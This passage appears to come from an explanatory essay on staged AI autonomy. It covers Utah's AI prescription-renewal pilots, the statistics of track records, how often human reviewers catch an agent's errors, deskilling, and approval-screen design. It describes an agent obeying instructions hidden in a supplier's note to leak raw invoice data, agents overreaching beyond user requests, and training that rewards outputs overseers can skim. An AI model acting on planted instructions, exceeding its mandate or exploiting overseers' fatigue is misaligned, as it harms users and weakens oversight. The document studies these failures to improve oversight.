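4. If the chance is too low, the component takes the traffic condition with the worst results and works out whether more or less obedience to each rule would help.
5. It looks for the nearest set of fines that should change drivers' behaviour in that direction, imposes them and goes back to the first step.

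The fifth step relies on estimates of what drivers want and how much they would pay for it. The simulation has four types of driver. "Brave rich" drivers want to go fast and will pay up to 2 units to break a rule, "brave middle class" drivers will pay up to 1, and "brave poor" and "cautious" drivers will pay nothing. If the four types are equally common, a fine of 1 leaves half of all drivers with a reason to speed, a fine of 2 leaves a quarter, and a fine of 3 leaves none. These shares are upper limits, because heavy traffic can stop drivers from speeding even if they would pay the fine.

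Dell'Anna and colleagues compared six strategies for the fourth step. Two check only whether the city is more likely to meet its goals when drivers obey a rule or when they break it. Two more estimate how large the change in behaviour has to be. The last two also take into account which rules drivers tended to break when the city missed its goals.

A simple case with invented numbers shows how the component can estimate the size of the change. Suppose the city meets its goals 90% of the time when drivers obey the speed limit and 40% of the time when they break it. Drivers currently break it 60% of the time, so the city meets its goals 60% of the time overall. The target is 80%. The required change in the rate of speeding is

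(0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.4

Speeding has to fall from 60% to 20%. With equal numbers of each type of driver, a fine of 2 might not be enough, since a quarter of drivers would still have a reason to speed. Only a fine of 3 would guarantee the result. If the city met its goals more often when drivers broke the rule, the component would try to increase violations and might cut the fine to zero.

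The researchers ran 12 experiments with different rules and mixtures of drivers. Each experiment had 256 possible settings, because each of two traffic conditions could have any of 16 combinations of the two fines. Between 3 and 96 of the settings met the target. The most consistent strategy, which estimates the necessary changes to all the rules together, needed about six revisions on average to find a setting that did. In the hardest experiment it needed about 12, while the weakest strategy needed up to 52 on average. When many settings met the target, simpler strategies did just as well.

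The advantage over guessing is smaller than the paper suggests. Dell'Anna and colleagues write that a random search would on average explore 98.8% of the settings in the hardest experiment, but that is the worst case. With three acceptable settings among 256, a random search that never repeats a setting would need about 63 revisions on average. The best strategy was still about five times as fast. In the easiest experiment, a random search would need fewer than two revisions, so learning could not help much.

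The component also had advantages that a bank or a city would lack. It had exact data on who had broken each rule and accurate estimates of drivers' preferences, and those preferences never changed. Fraudsters hide what they do and adapt quickly, so a delay that stops most fraud this month may stop much less next month. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that rapidly changing preferences would call for different learning methods.

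Outside a simulation, each revision is also an experiment on the people subject to the rules. In a city, 12 revisions would mean 12 changes in the fine for the same offence, and an unlucky run in the hardest experiment took 218 revisions. Drivers would find it hard to know what the fine was, and two people who drove at the same speed a week apart might pay different amounts only because the component was still learning.

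Like the component that valued a freeze at £20, this one considers only the goals it was given. The city's goals cover journey times and stationary cars, but not the burden of the fines. If a fine of 2 happened to give the best traffic, the component would choose it, even though only the "brave rich" would still have a reason to speed. A city might accept that result or find it unfair, but the component can't take unfairness into account unless someone has included it in the goals.

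An organisation can use what such a component learns without letting it set penalties. The component could act as controller, measuring which responses work, while people remain the legislator and approve each change to the table. This would be much less work than approving individual cases, since one change might govern thousands of payments. The bank could first test a proposed change on past payments, although old records can't show how fraudsters would react to it. If conditions changed too fast for people to approve every revision, the bank could let the component adjust the length of a delay within a narrow range and still have people decide when to freeze an account.

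## Does a good record at one stage justify the next?

Every stage gate relies on the assumption that a system that did well under close review will also do well with less. The US state of Utah is testing that assumption on prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule so that a company can try out an AI product. In its best-known trial, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and depression.

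The software may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software looks up her prescription history and asks about side effects, allergies and changes in her health. It then recommends a renewal or passes the request to a physician. It can't change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

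### Utah's three phases

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, physicians check less as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has acted |
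| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts differ on the details. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, for example, describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but under the agreement, physicians check every decision for those 1,000 patients.

The state has also tightened the requirement for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot used to advance once pharmacies had filled 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office still has to approve the move. If there were ten equally common groups, the old rule would have let them leave phase one after about 25 prescriptions each, instead of 250.

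The agreement requires the company to measure, among other things, how often the software approves requests and how often physicians agree with its decisions, but it sets no passing thresholds. The figure of 250 therefore determines only how much evidence the state collects before it decides.

### The first five months

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. They also judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

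At those rates, the software would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and physicians would question about 65 of them. It would escalate the other 280 requests, and physicians would consider about 87 of those escalations unnecessary. The software therefore seems to err more often towards caution. State officials welcomed this in a new system and wrote that they "aren't rushing" to reduce it, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026).

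A higher figure, 97%, also circulated. It is the share of cases in which at least one physician supported the software. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal was fine. This method can only raise the score, because renewals that the first physician approved were not sent to a second, who might have objected to some of them. Sending a random sample of all cases to a second physician would give a fairer figure.

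*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, since no system could agree with every physician when physicians disagree among themselves. However, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

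The physicians also based their judgements on the information the software had collected. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed what a prescription history can leave out, including recent kidney tests, new diagnoses and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. If a patient forgets to mention that her hospital stopped a medicine, the software may recommend it and the physician may agree, and the case would count as a success even though both were wrong.

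The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full health records. It argued that many ordinary renewals rest on no better information, because a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. This comparison is fair for judging whether the software makes care worse, but agreement between the software and a physician is still not a good measure of whether a renewal was safe.

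### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every renewal needs a clinical reassessment. They warned that patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

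State officials refused the next day, pointing out in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it didn't address whether results from phase one could justify phase two. The American College of Physicians has objected to phase two, expressing concern about any proposal to let AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

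About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The company had rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". But a physician had authorised every renewal, so the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of what the software would do alone.

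Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. The 12-month agreement ran to October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

Utah nevertheless widened the programme that month. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reported that three of the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises, and Nolla Health will issue initial prescriptions for acne creams.

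In Nolla's pilot, a physician must approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The state's account of such pilots gives longer intervals, with weekly reviews followed by a monthly sample of at least 10%.

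For Nolla and Expect Fitness, the state has also published the pass marks that Doctronic's agreement lacked. A pilot can apply to leave the first stage only if physicians agree with the software at least 95% of the time and the software has missed no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that must prevent it from prescribing. Doctronic would miss the 95% threshold on its 91% figure but meet it on its 97% figure, so the choice of measure could decide whether a pilot advances.

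### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. The software may still make errors, because a small sample can miss them by luck. If each renewal has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of no errors in 250 is

(1 − p)²⁵⁰

The chance of a clean record this long is 5% when the true error rate, p, is about 1.2%, and lower if p is higher. Statisticians call 1.2% the 95% upper bound on p. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this bound.

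| Cases reviewed, with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether an upper bound of 1.2% is good enough depends on how much harm an error can do. Over 100,000 renewals, that bound would allow up to 1,200 errors. The state might accept that for allergy tablets but not for blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. Ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without an error, far more than any phase-one pilot will collect.

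The state has partly dealt with this by treating dangerous medicines differently, with precautions that don't depend on a long record of success. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list. In its May memo, the office also proposed that the software ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal and that these patients see a physician after about 90 days.

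The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the software misunderstands a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's prescriptions wrong. In the extreme case, 250 prescriptions come from 125 patients, and the software gets each patient's two prescriptions either both right or both wrong. There are then only 125 independent cases, and the upper bound doubles to about 2.4%. Counting patients rather than prescriptions, as the original agreement did, avoids this problem.

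A requirement for no missed hard stops can mislead in a similar way, because only patients with a hard stop test it. If 300 people use an acne app and 20 of them have a condition that should prevent a prescription, a perfect score rests on those 20 cases, and the software could still miss up to about 14% of such patients. Agreement measured against the 95% mark is also imprecise in a small group. If physicians agree with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%.

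A system is more likely to pass by luck if it gets repeated attempts. Suppose the true correction rate is 10% in the earlier example of Weber and Taneja's promotion rule, with windows of 50 replies and a ceiling of 5%. The system has only an 11% chance of meeting the ceiling in any one window, but a 69% chance of meeting it at least once in ten windows. The rule's improvement condition would offer little protection, because an unusually good window will normally have a lower correction rate than the one three windows earlier. Requiring two good windows in a row would cut the chance of passing within ten windows to about 10%.

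### Errors that reviewers miss

These calculations assume that reviewers notice every error. In practice, the correction rate depends on both the software and the people checking it:

correction rate ≈ true error rate × catch rate

The catch rate is the share of real errors that reviewers notice. If the software gets 4% of cases wrong and reviewers notice a quarter of those errors, they correct only 1% of cases. Other combinations give the same result:

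| True error rate | Catch rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 4% | 25% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |

An organisation that knows only the correction rate can't tell these systems apart, even though one makes ten times as many errors as another. A clean record is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss errors. If they catch only 25% of errors, 250 cases without a correction give an upper bound of about 4.8% on the true error rate, compared with 1.2% if they catch every error.

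Tired reviewers can make a system appear to improve. Suppose a system gets 4% of decisions wrong and reviewers catch half of those errors, so they correct 2% of decisions. If fatigue lowers their catch rate to 25%, they correct only 1%, although the system makes as many errors as before. Under a rule that rewards a falling correction rate, this drop would count towards promotion to the next stage.

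Reviewers also reject good outputs, which pushes the correction rate up. Suppose 1% of renewals are wrong, and physicians object to all of those and to 8% of the good ones. They would then object to about 9% of all renewals. Something like this may have happened in Utah, since second physicians supported the software in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. The agreement rate can therefore make a system look worse than it is, as well as better.

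An organisation can estimate the catch rate from the planted test errors that Weber and Taneja recommend. If reviewers notice 10 of 40, the estimate is 25%, but with so few tests the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 41%. A correction rate of 1% would be compatible with an error rate of 2.4% to 7.9%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Physicians may easily spot an absurd dose but miss a renewal that looks sensible because the patient's file lacks a test result.

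### What changes when review ends

Ending prior review lets more errors reach patients even if the software performs as before. Suppose it gets 4% of renewals wrong. If physicians catch a quarter of those errors, the share of renewals that are wrong when they reach patients rises from 3% to 4% when prior review ends. If physicians catch 90%, the share rises tenfold, from 0.4% to 4%. The more errors physicians catch, the more accurately the state can estimate the error rate, but the more errors reaching patients will increase when prior review ends.

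The error rate may also change. A patient who knows that no physician will read her answers may be more willing to hide a side effect to get her tablets. Outside testers found potential weaknesses in Doctronic's system when people tried to misuse it, although state officials thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Results from honest patients in a closely supervised phase provide little evidence about how the system will perform with people who have learned which answers get approval.

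Reviewers also help to maintain the software. When a physician asks for a missing blood test, she protects that patient and shows engineers what the software omitted. With less review, engineers would learn about fewer mistakes, and faults they would once have fixed could persist.

Ending review could also benefit patients. A physician who delays an appropriate renewal to ask for an unnecessary test may leave the patient without medicine. The May memo cites an estimate linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 American deaths a year. That figure covers every reason for missed doses, including cost, so faster renewals could prevent only some of the deaths. The state had no robust evidence of benefits in its three-month update because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

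### When an old record no longer applies

A track record describes particular users, cases and software. If any of them changes, the old error rate may no longer hold.

The first users of a new service are rarely typical. In the May memo, state officials acknowledged that they couldn't yet say with confidence how safe the system was, partly because they didn't know what kinds of patients had chosen to use it. Suppose the software gets 1% of simple cases wrong and 10% of complicated ones. If nine in ten early users have simple cases, the overall error rate is 1.9%. If half of later users have complicated cases, the same software's error rate rises to 5.5%.

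Doctronic's early evidence came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the company's founders gained confidence from a study of urgent-care appointments held by video or phone. The software reached the same diagnosis as a clinician in four out of five cases, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99%. But urgent care mostly concerns new problems, while renewals concern long-term illness. According to the state's memo, a patient's history matters most in long-term care, and a good score in urgent care doesn't show whether the software can work without that history. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also described the pre-launch evidence as limited.

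Updates can also make a system's past record weaker evidence, even when they improve the system. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found many escalations too cautious. Those escalations made up about 9% of all requests. If the new version approved all of them, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%, and roughly one in nine approvals would be of a kind that the old version sent to a physician. The old agreement rate does not measure how well the new version separates these cases from the ones that need a physician.

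According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns that once a system is in use, companies may make significant changes to it without the scrutiny it received at first. One safeguard would be to run each new version on saved cases and have physicians review every decision that changes. This would be much cheaper than repeating phase one, but it would miss some faults. The software chooses its questions during the conversation, so a new version might ask something the old one didn't, and the saved transcript wouldn't include the patient's answer.

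### How supporters of staging respond

Supporters can reply that phase one only has to justify a trial of phase two, not prove that the software is safe alone. In phase two of the Utah plan, the software acts first, but physicians review every decision for 1,000 patients. The state can therefore see whether patients answer differently and whether errors increase, while physicians can still contact anyone affected. If careful reviewers found no errors in 1,000 independent cases, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 0.3%.

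The state would measure the error rate after prior approval ends, which is a strong reply to the worry that ending it changes the rate. This reply works less well for errors that do harm at once. A physician who reviews a prescription renewal the next day can phone the patient, but the patient may already have taken a dangerous combination of drugs.

In phase three, physicians check only a sample, but this can still reveal a common fault quickly. Suppose the software makes 2,000 renewals a month with a normal error rate of 1%, and physicians check a random 5% and notice every error in those 100 cases. The state restores full review if they find four or more errors in a month. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, full review would have about a 74% chance of being restored in the first month. If the error rate stayed at 1%, the chance of a false alarm would be only about 2% a month.

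The same sample is much worse at finding uncommon errors. If one renewal in 200 were wrong, physicians would have about a 39% chance of seeing one in a month. If they caught 25% of the errors they saw, the chance of catching one would fall to about 12%. Supporters therefore need planted errors in this phase as well, to tell whether a month with no reported errors reflects good software or inattentive reviewers.

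Staged plans also need a way to return to closer oversight. Utah's rules for the acne and exercise pilots require companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the pilot then returns to full physician review. Doctronic's three-phase plan has no such automatic trigger, although the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time. Even an automatic return depends on someone recognising the harm. The medical board's main worry was that patients would stay on outdated treatment for months or years, which may never produce an event to report.

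## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

A clean record means little unless reviewers notice most of the errors. In August 2026 Anthropic published a large test of whether they do. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. The testers had to approve an agent's actions as they worked. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

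Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Those totals are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
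| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had also checked every command the classifier allowed, together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers refused only 5% of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

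Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Tiredness or habit probably explains much of this. But people who click through requests quickly also reach the fiftieth sooner, so the testers who got that far may have been more careless to begin with.

A stage gate that relies on reviewers' corrections would not work at catch rates this low. If reviewers caught every error, 250 cases without a correction would put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.2%. At a catch rate of 13.6%, that bound rises to about 9%, and at 5% it rises to about 24%.

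### What the test leaves out

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and the dangerous command never ran. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the request. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result can't show whether a few careful people would have caught most such commands and everyone else almost none.

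The flagged sessions from real use described earlier suggest the same thing. Serious unrequested harm was more than twice as common under manual approval as in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity, so it probably doesn't depend on where Anthropic set the threshold for "serious", but it may still exist because users chose their mode.

### Why other reviewers did better

Two smaller experiments found much higher catch rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, using one of four approval screens. With the plainest screen, volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

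In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed each action themselves, some relied on automated review, and others wrote rules in advance. Yan's figures imply that the people who reviewed each action stopped about 60% of the overreach. Automated review stopped about 54%.

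| Experiment | Harmful requests each person saw | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Coding study with paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Volunteers using a plain approval screen | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Simulated day, every action approved by hand | 7 of 18 | About 60% |

The most likely reason for the difference is how rare the harmful requests were. Someone who has already refused two bad requests will expect a third, and so has more reason to read the next request than someone who has approved 40 harmless ones. The volunteers also had nothing to do except review, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done. Real work resembles the coding study in both respects, so the higher figures probably overstate how often ordinary reviewers catch harmful requests.

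Whether reviewers catch errors also depends on what the request shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went through without a prompt, for example because the user had switched prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script may contain anything, so even a careful reviewer can't tell from the request whether to approve it.

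### Advice that reviewers distrust but still absorb

Most of the testers approved too readily, as the theory of automation bias predicts. Experiments on hiring and lending found a different problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) worked with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

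The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first had 528 members of the public play the part of applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. The professionals then chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. About a third had no help, another third had advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

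The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this pattern algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

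The advice still changed whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women, but with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, partly because professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences. People in this experiment often disagreed with the software, and its bias still affected their decisions. So if a bank's analysts often disagree with its fraud detector, that doesn't prove their review is independent.

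Gaudeul and colleagues cite other research in which people accept advice that fits what they already believe. In two experiments on this tendency, participants received predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. But they more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Reviewers who behave this way correct some errors and accept others depending on whom the errors hurt, a difference that an average catch rate would not show.

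These results don't really contradict Anthropic's. Approving a request is an easy default because it lets the user get on with her work, but a recruiter has to pick somebody whatever the software advises. Most people also have opinions about job applicants but not about shell commands.

Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the work for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The legal duty to give reviewers training and authority would address only some of these problems, because a reviewer with both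 may still share the system's bias or put her employer's interests first.

### Does working with AI erode skill?

Reviewers need to know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. The best-known evidence that AI weakens this skill comes from colonoscopy, which doctors use to look for adenomas (growths that can turn into bowel cancer). In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

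The study compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 eligible examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but that adjustment doesn't rule out an effect from busier clinics. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas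 in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, loss of unaided skill can't be the whole explanation, because these doctors had the AI's help.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies this as the only direct evidence of skill loss and treats it as an early signal. A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

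| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group.

When their unaided skill was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their study left out polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a drop in the detection of those. Their result for experienced doctors is also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%.

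The Polish study's timing is more relevant to a bank that plans to fall back on its analysts, because if the fraud detector fails, they have to work without it the same day, not after months of getting used to its absence. But nobody has shown that what happens to doctors looking for polyps also happens to people checking payments. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more studies are needed and that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

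### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) generalize from findings like these to argue that people get worse at oversight by doing it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They still want human oversight, and two of the three also co-wrote the 2025 case against fully autonomous agents.

An overseer has to keep track of what the agent is doing, know enough about the work to spot a mistake, and stay willing to question what she sees. Agents make this difficult from the start. She is usually also the user, so she has to check the agent while using it to pursue her own goal. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent also does the work that used to keep her in practice,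 she is less able to recognise a serious failure when it comes than she was on her first day. Bainbridge made much the same point about plant operators in 1983.

Mitchell and her co-authors describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident summary that she can skim. If training counts her approval as success, the next version will produce more such summaries. These are harder to scrutinise, so she will approve even more. This can happen without the developer intending it. An organisation that uses stage gates could also give the system more autonomy because of the same approvals.

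The argument combines a decline in attention with a decline in skill, which need different evidence. Attention can fall within an hour and recover after a rest, and the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is good evidence of that kind of decline. Skill takes longer to lose and rebuild, and the colonoscopy studies have mixed results on whether doctors lose it at all. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis that the paper doesn't test. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, which is some evidence that experience helps, although an interruption doesn't necessarily mean they caught an error.

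The three researchers consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Others object that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The researchers answer that nobody has demonstrated such a system, and that training AI on human preferences relies on the same tired people whose judgement is in doubt.

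A harder objection for them is that software may be the better checker. They accept automated checks for things that don't require judgement, and would save human attention for decisions that do. But deciding whether a command is dangerous seems to require judgement, and the classifier did it far better than the testers. For that kind of decision, the case for a human check has to depend on reviewers having better conditions than the testers had.

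### Better information

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen would help reviewers. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into "report.csv", then asks to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user has approved the recipient and the agent is allowed to use email. The reviewer can spot the problem only if she knows what went into the file.

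Each of the four screens went to 20 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
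| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but with so few volunteers that difference could be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the organised screen did no better than the log, and volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each.

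The better screen has drawbacks that grow when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are unsafe and reviewers behave as the volunteers did. Moving from the plainest screen to the best one would stop about three more unsafe actions, but reviewers would also refuse about 58 more safe ones and take nearly five more hours. That could be worthwhile for payments to strangers but not for edits to a draft. The estimate is also optimistic, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them more reason to stay alert.

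### Fewer, larger decisions

Another remedy is to have people approve a whole plan instead of each step, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, offers a possible reason. Plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while the format most products use, a command shown on a single line, gives them the least.

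But an agent may not follow its plan, even a good one. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Reviewing the finished work isn't enough either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. An agent could send the customer database to the wrong place and still deliver a perfect program. Software therefore has to stop the agent from departing from the approved plan, or refer the matter back to the user when it does.

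Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of requests does not necessarily improve reviewers' attention. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group stopped only about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% for people who reviewed every action by hand.

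Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so the rules themselves let few through. A rule saves attention only if the user is willing to choose "allow" or "never", but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Perhaps they felt that their rules already protected them, or judged whether they would ever want such an action rather than whether they had asked for it this time. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause, but it does show that fewer requests don't automatically lead to more careful answers.

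### Planted errors

Planting known errors is the most direct way to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Mitchell and her co-authors recommend it, and suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a planted-error test with one error per person. The software changed only the text of the request, so nobody was harmed when a tester approved it.

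A bank could do the same with invented holds. If each of its ten analysts reviews 400 cases a week and one in 100 is invented, the team sees 40 invented holds a week. That is enough for the bank to notice a catch rate as poor as 13.6% within a week or two. Each analyst sees only four a week, so it would take months to judge any of them fairly.

Planting errors regularly might also improve reviewers' attention by making errors less rare. That would fit the higher catch rates in the smaller experiments, though none of these experiments tested it. The three researchers also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adjust to whatever their employer measures. An analyst who fears for her bonus might hold every unusual payment to be safe. The bank's catch rate would then be high, but the wrongful holds would anger many customers, so the bank needs to count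 those too.

### Judging before seeing the answer

An employer can also have the reviewer record her own view before she sees the machine's output. The bank's analyst would look at the payment and the account history, decide whether to hold the payment, and only then see the risk score. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and it leaves a record of her unaided judgment. A second analyst could review the cases where her decision conflicts with the score.

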